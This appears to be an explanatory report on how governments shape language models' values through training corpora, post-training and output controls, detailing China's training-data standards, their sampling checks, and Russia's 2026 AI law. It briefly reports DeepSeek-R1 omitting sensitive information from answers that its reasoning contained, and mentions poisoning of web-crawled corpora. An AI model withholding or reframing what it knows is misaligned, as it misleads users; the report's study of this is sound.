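# How Governments Try to Shape Language Models' Values Through Pretraining Data

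## At which points can a government shape the values a language model expresses?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a corpus, the text its developer assembles for training, and the developer then trains it further to answer questions as an assistant. People ask these models political, historical and moral questions, and some governments want to influence the answers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires the models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the techniques that make models follow human preferences, cites reports of similar state efforts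 in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran.

A government can try to shape the values a language model expresses by regulating the text the model learns from, the later training that teaches it how to respond, or the answers it gives once it is in use.

### From web crawl to answer

Most developers disclose little about how they build their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, then dropped pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut the total to 9.7 billion. Software then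 sorted these documents into 480 batches by topic (24 topics, including politics) and quality (20 grades), and the team chose how much of each batch to use. In one example, the worst 40% of a topic is left out and the best 5% appears seven times. The final mix, which also included scientific papers and computer code, contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from web pages.

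Each of these operations could serve a political purpose. A blocklist used to remove pornography can also remove a newspaper's website. A quality filter learns from examples of good text, so whoever picks the examples decides what counts as good. The repetition step could repeat a party newspaper as easily as a physics tutorial. A regulator could ban certain sites, set a minimum share for approved sources or restrict who may supply the data, and a developer could comply mostly with tools it already has.

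Developers next pretrain the model on the corpus, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make each actual next word more probable. Over 90% of the computing for Olmo 3 went into building the base model, the version that exists before it is trained to behave as an assistant. The procedure is the same whatever the text, so a regulator who wants to influence values at this step must do so through the corpus.

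It has become harder to say where pretraining ends. Olmo 3 went through a further stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens of selected text that included sample instructions and worked reasoning. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models such as GLM-5 and Kimi-Dev have midtraining stages of hundreds of billions of tokens, and their developers rarely explain how they chose the data. Midtraining data belong with the corpus because the model is still learning by predicting text, but a rule that mentions only "pretraining data" might not cover them. Researchers also use continued pretraining, in which they train a finished base model to predict a new, smaller set of documents. This lets them test the effect of particular texts without paying for a new model.

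A base model is not yet much use to the public because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts it, and may answer a question with more questions. Developers change this in post-training. They first fine-tune the model on many questions with good example answers, which makes those answers more probable. People then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In the classic version of the method, a second model learns to predict these judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A regulator could supply the example answers on sensitive subjects, decide who may compare answers, or demand that the scoring penalise certain opinions. Olmo 3's largest version needed about nine days of post-training, against 47 for everything before it, so intervening at this stage takes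 much less training time than intervening earlier.

The remaining controls operate while the model is in use. An operator can begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. Separate filtering software can block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports that, of 646 politically sensitive prompts sent to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 through its developer's own service, four produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced blank responses.

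A subtler option is to alter how a model chooses words. At each step, a model scores every candidate for the next word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes a hypothetical state system that changes these scores from z to z + λs, where s is an adjustment derived from official guidelines and λ sets its strength. The model's parameters don't change, and its answers on other subjects can remain ordinary. The paper presents this as technically feasible but doesn't suggest that any company does it.

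Governments can also ask about every stage of a model's development and deployment without dictating any of them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which implements the American executive order, lets agencies ask vendors what they did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, what their system prompts contain and which outputs their filters restrict. Agencies may also ask about changes a vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. But they should avoid demanding the model's parameters where practicable, so they depend on the vendor's own account for much of this information.

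### Three methods of control

A corpus mandate is a binding state rule on what the pretraining corpus must or must not contain. It can be an exclusion, inclusion or provenance rule. A post-training requirement governs the fine-tuning data, the data labelers or the objectives of the later training. An output rule governs what the finished model may, must or must not answer, however the developer achieves it. The examples below are invented.

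| Rule | What it controls | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus mandate: exclusion rule | Content or sources that developers must leave out | "No corpus may contain pages from the websites on the ministry's list." |
| Corpus mandate: inclusion rule | Content that developers must put in, or its share | "The state news agency must supply 5% of all text in the national language." |
| Corpus mandate: provenance rule | Where the data come from, or who collected them | "Developers may use only text that a licensed domestic company has collected." |
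| Post-training requirement | Example answers, labellers or training objectives | "Anyone who rates answers about national history must hold a state certificate." |
| Output rule | The finished model's answers | "A model must describe the disputed province as national territory." |

In practice, regulation often combines these points of intervention. China has a standard for training data, and its 2023 measures also require lawful training data, a security assessment before a service opens to the public, and screening and retraining to prevent illegal content. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 enforcement campaign that affected both training data and output. The Chinese internet regulator reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for web crawling, while other firms had improved their filters.

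A rule about a model's outputs lets the developer choose how to comply. A company that must keep a subject out of its model's answers may add a filter, change its fine-tuning data or delete text on the subject from the pretraining corpus. A conspicuous gap in a corpus is therefore weak evidence that a government regulated the corpus itself, since the developer may have cut the text to comply with a rule about answers.

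### What counts as a value

Researchers infer a model's values from its answers because nobody can read them off its parameters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated factual questions, such as "What is the current immigration rate?", from ones that call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration. They asked a model 50 judgement questions on each of 11 topics, collected five answers to each question, and had another model, GPT-4o, estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They defined the model's value on a topic as the averages of these estimates. A model that averages 70% neutral and 20% supportive on immigration therefore has a different value from one that averages 30% neutral and 60% supportive, though the definition leaves open whether either model has convictions.

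Researchers use several more specific measures for questions that touch on a government. One is favourability, which is how positive an answer is towards that government. A human or machine judge usually sees two answers to the same question and picks the more favourable one. This comparison doesn't measure whether either answer is accurate.

Refusals are easier to count than omissions or false answers. Pan and Xu searched for stock phrases of apology or inability in answers below 100 characters. To count omissions, someone must first decide which facts a proper answer must contain. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model in their study wrote about lawful management of the internet and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Some false answers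 reflect a lack of knowledge, since models from outside China were also completely wrong in 6 to 10% of their answers to the same questions, compared with 8 to 22% for the Chinese models.

Framing is the hardest of these to detect, since the user receives a fluent and relevant reply. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that describe images in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They counted an answer as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's official account, for example by presenting detention facilities in Xinjiang as "vocational training centers", and they scored refusals separately. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose, so an audit of refusals alone would have found the models becoming more open. The trend need not reflect a decision about censorship,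 because the generations also differ in size and, in one case, in design.

Researchers can lastly measure a model's values by giving it fixed choices. They might ask whether a woman should report her brother's crime to the police, and count how often the model puts the law before the family. A change of wording can reverse the model's choice, so a single answer is weak evidence. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used 239 political statements from European voting guides instead of moral dilemmas. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement by varying the wording and repeating every version 30 times. A score near 1 means that the model consistently agrees with a statement, a score near −1 that it consistently disagrees, and a score near 0 that its answers are inconsistent.

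### Knowledge and stance

A model may fail to describe a protest because its training corpus contained nothing about it, or because later training or a filter suppresses what the model learned. The user sees much the same thing either way. Someone with access to the model may be able to recover suppressed knowledge, but missing knowledge has to come from new text.

DeepSeek-R1 offers some evidence on this, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 72 of the topics that Qiu and colleagues tested, about 11% of those that received a reply, the reasoning contained key terms from the prompt but the final answer contained none. This is weak evidence that the model had the relevant information, since a model can restate a question without having any information about it. Stronger evidence comes from a second comparison, in which Qiu and colleagues had a related model, DeepSeek-V3,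 write answers from R1's reasoning. They found that R1's own answers often left out or reworded sensitive content from that reasoning. In those cases the information was available to the model, and something after pretraining probably kept it out of the reply.

Training data can also leave gaps in a model's knowledge. Pan and Xu point out that decades of online censorship have left little Chinese-language text about topics such as protests and other collective action. A corpus mandate can widen these gaps and change the opinions a model absorbs, whereas a filter can only change what reaches the user.

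### A slanted corpus without a mandate

The censorship behind those gaps long predates language models, and no one designed it to influence them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes direct control of a model from the indirect influence a state gains by controlling what its media publish. Developers train models on available text, which includes a great deal that governments publish for free.

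In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus, for the websites of state media, a category that includes both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly from independent publishers blocking the crawlers that collect web text. These figures apply the 2025 classification to every year, and that classification moved the US government's own broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Under the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of every kind made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

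Smaller languages are far more exposed to state media, which account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. The Chinese figure is 0.2%, but counting by website misses state text copied to other sites. Waight and colleagues found that most of the Chinese state text they traced in another corpus was outside known government and news sites.

Rules with no political purpose can also tilt training data toward state-controlled media. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), an openly documented multilingual model, excluded every document whose owner had opted out of AI crawling. Independent publishers have opted out far more often than state-controlled ones, so a law that required all developers to do the same would probably raise state-controlled outlets' share of the news in training data.

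Training data can also be slanted without a government's involvement. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six English-language training sets they examined, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. The models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training data, in most cases before any post-training, but this does not establish that the data caused the positions. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that outsiders can also deliberately add text to web-crawled corpora through public comment sections.

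An investigator who finds state text in a corpus, or a model that repeats official phrases, can infer only that the text was available to collect. Showing that a government ordered its inclusion would require further evidence, such as the order itself or a share of state text well above what an ordinary crawl yields.

### Two questions for each method

Each of the three methods raises the questions of what effect it has, how long the effect lasts and how to detect it. The effect is the change in favourability, refusal, omission, framing or choices compared with the same model without the intervention. A filter on a company's website stops applying as soon as someone runs the model on their own computer, while a fact missing from the corpus stays missing until someone supplies it. Changes from post-training fall somewhere between, and experiments are needed to find out how well they survive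 retraining.

How much outsiders can detect depends on what they can access. Anyone who can chat with a model can count refusals, compare answers in two languages, or test for memorisation by giving the model the start of a distinctive phrase and seeing whether it completes the phrase word for word. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more closely, because they can download, inspect and retrain its parameters. However, its developer usually keeps the corpus private and may also keep the base model private, as with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. Without the base model, outsiders cannot directly compare the model before and after post-training. Only a fully open release such as Olmo 3 lets them search the training text. If an operator adjusts the word scores at run time, outsiders cannot detect this even from the complete parameters and training data, because the change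 is made in the operator's own software.

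## What do China's rules require of training text?

China's main rules on training text limit how much objectionable material a corpus may contain but do not oblige developers to include any particular text. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025, developers check every source for "illegal and unhealthy" information, reject any source with more than 5% of it, and filter the rest. An assessor then inspects a sample by hand, and at least 96% of the items must be free of such content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2026.

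### From forbidden answers to forbidden text

The standard builds on a binding regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with the agreement of six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public.

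Article 4 of the measures requires providers to uphold the core socialist values, twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, among them patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also lists what a service must not generate, such as incitement to subvert state power. The measures are much less specific about training data. Article 4 requires providers to guard against discrimination when they select it, and Article 7 requires them to use lawful sources and try to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

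GB/T 45654 applies the list of forbidden outputs to training text as well. Its Appendix A repeats the list almost item by item, under a heading that covers both training data and generated content. To follow the standard, a developer therefore has to remove these kinds of content from the corpus, even if it also filters the model's answers.

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may ignore unless another rule makes it binding. In practice, they have a strong reason to follow this one. According to its introduction, the standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and it supports their filing, testing and evaluation. Officials can use it in the security assessment that these services need before they open. The data chapter therefore probably works much like a mandate on training text for a company that needs official clearance,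 though it isn't strictly one.

It is uncertain how firmly officials apply the standard. CSET doubts that the stricter provisions are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. But Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so large developers can probably meet its requirements.

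### Checking sources and filtering the text

Chapter 4 of the standard requires a developer to take a random sample from each proposed source before collecting any data. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. Staff may inspect the sample by hand, search it for keywords or run a classification model (a program trained to sort text into categories). If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source.

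After collection, the developer samples the source again, because the collected material may differ from the first sample. A source above the 5% limit in this second check must not be used for training. The chapter sets no minimum sample size for either check. An assessor later reads at least 10% of the developer's records of these checks and confirms that the developer left out sources above the limit, so this stage of the assessment depends heavily on the developer's own records.

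A limit that applies to whole sources can remove a lot of harmless text. If 6% of the articles on a newspaper's website breach the rules, the developer has to reject the entire site, including its football reports and recipes. If 4% of the pages on a ten-million-page website breach the rules, the developer can still use the site but has to filter out the 400,000 offending pages.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a single source. The newspaper fails the 5% test if its whole website is treated as one source. But its articles could arrive inside a large open dataset that stays below 5% overall. The developer would then have to find and remove the offending articles one by one, and could keep the football reports. Two developers could follow the standard and end up with quite different amounts of foreign journalism.

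Developers must also use several sources for each language and each type of data, and if they use foreign data, they must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. "Foreign" means from outside mainland China, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The assessor accepts a corpus that contains no foreign data, or one with a reasonable proportion of foreign and domestic data in the same batch. A wholly foreign corpus fails, but because the rules set no numerical ratio, officials have wide discretion over mixed ones.

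The rule classifies text as domestic or foreign by where it comes from, regardless of its language or opinions. A mainland archive of English physics papers counts as domestic, while a Taiwanese newspaper counts as foreign even though it publishes in Chinese. A developer could therefore raise its domestic share considerably without adding any political text.

Developers must also keep records showing where their data came from and that they had the right to use it. They need contracts for commercial data, authorisation for text users typed in, and licences for open-source datasets. They must not collect pages whose owners have blocked crawlers. This restriction probably raises state media's share of the news they collect, as with the opt-outs that Apertus respected.

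Finally, the developer must filter all training data before using it, with keywords, classification models, manual checks or other methods. This step applies to every document in the sources admitted to the corpus after sampling.

### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

The standard counts 29 risks as illegal and unhealthy information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people, including privacy and reputation. The remaining eight come under violations of the core socialist values:

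- inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or interests, or harming the country's image
- inciting separatism, or damaging national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- stirring up hatred between ethnic groups
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

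Content moderators in many countries would recognize some of these categories, but others are much more open to interpretation. The appendix gives no test for when a text harms the country's image or damages social stability, so an accurate report about a protest might or might not violate the rules. Introducing its translation of a related draft standard with the same list, CSET described the rules as covering criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The last item covers everything else the law prohibits, so the list can grow without any change to the standard.

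All eight items are prohibitions. Adding patriotic text doesn't help a developer pass this test, and a corpus of cookbooks and computer code could pass it. The test also gives all 29 risks equal weight. A document that exposes someone's phone number counts as one failure, as does a document that calls for Tibetan independence, so the overall pass rate doesn't show how much political text remains.

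Appendix B of the standard describes a keyword library that developers are expected to build. It should contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks above and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The appendix doesn't provide any keywords, so each company writes its own list, and one may delete text on a subject that another keeps.

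Developers should update the keyword library at least once a week. A new keyword can help clean the next pretraining corpus or block a question to a model already in use, but it doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned.

Keyword filtering is also a crude way to remove an opinion. A simple filter removes both a banned organisation's leaflet and a police notice condemning the organisation, because both contain its name. A language model trained on the remaining text learns less about the organisation and doesn't learn the official view of it either. A classification model can in principle distinguish the two documents. Under Appendix B, classification models should cover all 29 risks, plus two about inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

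### What a sample of 4,000 can establish

The assessor checks the filtered data in two ways, and the data must pass both. For each type of data, such as text or images, people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. The assessor also uses keyword searches, classification models or similar tools to check at least 10% of the total volume, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. Like the keyword library, these figures are in Appendix B, which the standard labels "for reference".

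A hand-checked sample of 4,000 items may contain at most 160 failures, but the number the assessor finds depends partly on chance. If p is the true share of failing items in the corpus and n is the sample size, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.04 and n = 4,000, the standard error is about 0.31 percentage points, or about 12 items. An assessor who finds exactly 160 failures can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is between roughly 3.4% and 4.6%.

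The same calculation gives the chance that a corpus passes the manual check:

| True share of failing items | Expected failures in 4,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 140 | 96% |
| 4% | 160 | 52% |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

A random sample of 4,000 items is quite good for distinguishing a corpus with 3% offending items from one with 5%, even if the corpus has billions of documents, because corpus size hardly affects the sample's precision. The check also makes the filtering step necessary, since a corpus in which every source sits exactly at the 5% limit would almost certainly fail. The developer would have to remove about a fifth of the offending items to bring the share down to 4%.

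Human judgement is a larger source of error. The calculation assumes that assessors classify every item correctly. If they misjudge 1% of items in the same direction, the count changes by 40, more than three times the standard error. Errors or disagreements of that size seem likely with a category as vague as harm to the country's image.

The machine check covers far more text, so chance affects the result very little, but the check may not be independent of the developer's filter. Appendix B does not require separate tools, so a developer can clean its corpus with a keyword list and a classification model, and the assessor can then use the same tools on the result. Nearly everything will pass, because the filter has already removed whatever these tools recognise. Such a check confirms that the developer ran its filter, but it can't find text that the filter missed.

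In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the 4% of documents allowed to fail would contain 400 billion tokens if they were of average length, four times as much text as Olmo 3 was trained on in its whole midtraining stage. The 4% is a maximum. A good filter may leave much less, and much of that could be pornography, personal data or pirated books. Still, a developer could pass with a great deal of forbidden political text in its corpus.

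The sample will almost always miss rare subjects. If one document in a million discusses a particular massacre, a corpus of ten billion documents would contain about 10,000 of them, but a sample of 4,000 has only a 0.4% chance of including even one. Even if an assessor finds no failures among 4,000 items, the true share of failures could still be as high as about 0.075%, at 95% confidence, or 7.5 billion tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus.

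If assessors sample honestly and judge consistently, the manual check can guarantee that the share of failing items isn't much above 4%. It can't guarantee that a particular event, argument or document is absent from the corpus, that the remaining text is favourable to the government, or that the finished model will give approved answers. The standard has separate rules for data labelling and safety fine-tuning, and separate tests of the model's answers.

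### The standard for pretraining data

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) translates a draft from spring 2024. The final version is considerably stricter, and its full Chinese text is available as *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

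| Subject | Draft of 2024 | Final text of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal and unhealthy content in a source | No limit | At most 5% |
| Filtering | Identify and record risky content, and filter out enough of it to make harmful outputs less likely | Filter all data and remove illegal and unhealthy content |
| Foreign data | No rule on the mix | Pair with a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch |
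| Share of each source | No minimum | At least 1% of its type of data |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | Required for text, with no minimum size |
| Final sample | 96% by hand, 98% by machine | The same |

The companion standard puts the pass rates in its main text, so a company that claims to follow it has to meet them. In GB/T 45654, they appear in a reference appendix and are less binding. The draft specified the size of the keyword library in a normative appendix, which is part of the requirements, but the final version leaves out the size.

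The final text also contains a stricter check that fits awkwardly with the 96% threshold. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items from the processed data. The data passes if none of them contain illegal or unhealthy information, or if the developer has recorded the offending items and kept them out of training. If 1% of the corpus contains such information, the sample will include about ten offending items. A developer that records and removes those ten could satisfy the check while millions of similar documents stay in the corpus. The check would be more useful if the developer treated the ten as evidence of a fault in its filter, but the text doesn't require the developer to filter the corpus again.

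Requiring every source to supply at least 1% of its type of data limits a developer to 100 sources of Chinese text and 100 of English text. An ordinary web crawl draws on millions of websites, so it would break the rule if each website counted as a separate source. The corresponding assessment criterion refers to open-source datasets, which suggests that a developer may count a whole dataset as one source. The rule would then be easy to meet and would have little influence on which websites end up in the corpus.

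This standard's wording on foreign data is more precise than the main standard's, because it requires domestic text in the same training batch. Engineers usually use "batch" to mean the examples a model processes between two updates of its parameters. The standard probably means something larger, since it requires developers to isolate and label each batch of data so that they can trace its contents. Whatever a batch's size, a developer would have to mix foreign and domestic text throughout training, rather than train on foreign text alone for weeks and add the domestic text at the end. The standard again leaves the proportion undefined.

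Traceability is perhaps the most useful part of the standard for a regulator, because an official who finds a forbidden claim in the corpus can trace it to its source. The developer must record the page address for every web document, the dataset name and supplier for data from another organisation, and the service and a user identifier for users' text. The assessor checks these labels on at least 1,000 samples for each type of source.

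SAMR's text also requires developers to assess whether their training data are truthful, but it does not explain how or give examples. The Chinese government often decides which account of an event is official, so this requirement could become another means of political control. But developers may equally use the assessment to remove medical myths and invented statistics.

### The rise and fall of a culture requirement

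In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a rule that came closer to requiring particular content. The draft measures, published in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. For both pretraining and fine-tuning, Article 10 required providers to use datasets that conform to the core socialist values and 体现中华优秀传统文化 ("embody fine traditional Chinese culture").

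The requirement that datasets embody traditional culture meant that they had to include certain material. Conformity with the core values, by contrast, can mean that a dataset contains nothing forbidden, which a developer can try to achieve by deleting text. The clause on traditional culture did not specify which works to include or what share of a dataset they should make up. Taken literally, it applied to every dataset a provider used, including collections of computer code or customer complaints. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called turning this requirement into concrete compliance measures a major challenge.

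The final measures dropped the clause on traditional culture from the requirements for training data. The regulator and four other bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. In the full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 11 requires the data to have lawful sources and to comply with the law and the requirements of the core socialist values. The measures don't explain the change, but a plausible reason is that the clause was hard to comply with or that compliance was hard to check.

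Other parts of the final text are stricter about values. The draft's list of prohibited content included threats to national security and damage to ethnic unity. The final list adds several items, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, content contrary to the core socialist values and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. The regulators removed a demand for approved content from the rules on training text and lengthened the list of answers a service must not give.

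Article 11 has a firmer legal basis than either standard because it is part of a binding regulation. Its requirement that training data conform to the core values is therefore a corpus mandate in the full sense, but it applies to a narrow group of services. The final text covers services that offer continuing emotional interaction and excludes tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research that don't offer it. A general-purpose chatbot without such a function falls outside the regulation and remains under the 2023 measures. The article's duties apply when a provider itself trains a model or processes training data. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may fine-tune that model, but it had no part in choosing the pretraining corpus.

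Providers must carry out a safety assessment when they launch such a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they handled their training data. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to stop the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a company that can afford to pretrain a large model, so losing the service is a much greater threat.

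### Text that the state supplies

A government can also influence a corpus by offering developers text they want. Article 6 of the 2023 measures promotes public platforms for training data and the orderly release of public data, but it doesn't require developers to use them. This is based on the English translation hosted by CYRILLA, a database of laws on digital rights. State media such as People's Daily Online are obvious potential suppliers, but the data requirements in GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652 don't name it or any other company.

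Developers may still find such text attractive under the two standards. A supplier whose articles have already passed official censorship is unlikely to exceed the 5% limit. Its text also counts as domestic, which helps to balance foreign data. A state body can readily provide the contract and the assurances about source, quality and safety that the main standard requires for commercial data. The rules could therefore increase the amount of state text in Chinese corpora without requiring developers to include it. Measuring that increase would require knowing which data developers actually used, not just which datasets were available.

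The government's recent plans for training data have broader economic aims. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) translates a draft plan that the government opened for comment in April 2026 and finalised on 8 June. The plan aims to increase the quantity and quality of data for AI across industries. CSET describes it as a response to a growing data shortage, particularly for systems such as robots that act in the physical world. A state-backed dataset is therefore not necessarily an attempt to shape values, since data such as factory sensor readings has little to do with a model's political opinions.

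The shortage also gives the government a reason to be careful with exclusion rules. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Lin (2025) argued that Chinese training data are too scarce, too poor in quality and too scattered, partly because of regulation. Lin recommended "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出), under which regulators would be more permissive about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out. The two standards, issued in the same month as the article, require checks on both.

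## What have Russia and other governments required of training text?

In March 2026 Russia proposed reserving a special legal status for language models trained on Russian data. The government dropped that condition in June, before the bill reached parliament. The law that President Vladimir Putin signed in July instead requires models with the status to conform to Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Officials plan to judge this from the models' answers. The European Union regulates training data only for high-risk uses, mainly to prevent discrimination. Singapore, Norway and Switzerland have paid for training text in local languages but have not required any company to use it.

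### The data rule that Russia dropped

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on the first draft of its AI law on 18 March 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Russia*. The draft had three categories of approved model. "Trusted" models could work with government bodies and critical infrastructure once they had a certificate and an entry in a state register. "Sovereign" and "national" models would receive state support, and the government could make their use compulsory in cases it chose. Sovereign and national models had to be created entirely in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, using data from Russian sources, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026).

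It is not obvious what makes data Russian. *Russia Unveils New AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm mv.legal, described the condition as training on datasets that Russian entities had formed in Russia. On that reading, a Moscow company could download the English Wikipedia, clean it and have a Russian dataset. The articles would not count if the text itself had to come from a Russian source.

Under both readings, the rule concerns the origin of a text, so an essay against the president would count as Russian just as a speech by the president would. Other Russian laws limit what people can publish, so a corpus of Russian sources would probably lean towards the government, but the draft law did not require this.

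The rule would have applied only to developers who wanted their models to have sovereign or national status. Other companies could have trained on foreign text and sold their models to private customers. But the more uses the government reserved for sovereign and national models, the less voluntary the rule would have become.

Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports that Russian companies objected that no existing model met all the criteria for sovereignty, since every Russian developer used foreign components and open datasets. They also predicted that costs would rise, products would launch more slowly and development would move to other countries. The companies had an obvious interest in looser rules, but their claim about datasets is plausible because a Russian developer who gave up foreign text would lose most of the web.

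The government's June revision cut the bill from 21 articles to 13. It removed the trusted category, the requirement to train only on data of Russian origin and the requirement that only Russian citizens develop the model. A presidential council on civil legislation had also criticised the first draft, finding that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The companies' objection is the more likely reason the data rule changed, because it was directly about that rule.

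Companies had less success with the clause on values. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill in three readings on 7 and 8 July. Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* reported that the law kept "consideration and respect" for traditional values as a general principle, although businesses had questioned it. Companies may have found this easier to accept than a ban on foreign data. A ban would have disqualified their models at once, while the burden of a values check depends on how strictly officials apply it.

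The upper house approved the law on 17 July, and the government published the signed text on 26 July, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. It is now Law No. 243-FZ.

### What the status requires and offers

The law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that learn from data, perform many intellectual tasks at a human level or above, and serve as a basis for other software. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, give YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples. A developer may seek one of two kinds of status:

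| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian legal entity | A Russian legal entity |
| Components | Russian only | Russian, or foreign under an open licence |
| User requests and stored data | In Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Conformity with Russian law and traditional values | Required | Required |

A company counts as Russian if the state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half of its votes, so a foreign partner can hold a minority share. In June, an industry source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and that Yandex's qualified as national. Sberbank is a state bank.

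Two requirements for sovereign models could still affect training text. A sovereign model's components must be Russian, and if officials treated a dataset as a component, something like the March rule would return. Denuo also notes that the model's development must be fully reproducible, including its training and initial coefficients. Repeating a training run requires the original data, so a developer would presumably have to keep the corpus. Officials could then ask to see it, although the law sets no standard for its contents.

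Developers of sovereign and national models can receive financial, property, guarantee and information support. They may also copy publicly accessible works for training without the owner's permission, and apparently without paying, as long as they do not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. This exception may influence Russian corpora more than the abandoned data rule would have, because it lets developers use a great deal of text. According to Denuo, it covers both Russian and foreign works.

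The government can also require the use of sovereign or national models in certain cases. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems in particular, but the law doesn't limit the requirement to them. Companies may keep using foreign models where the requirement doesn't apply.

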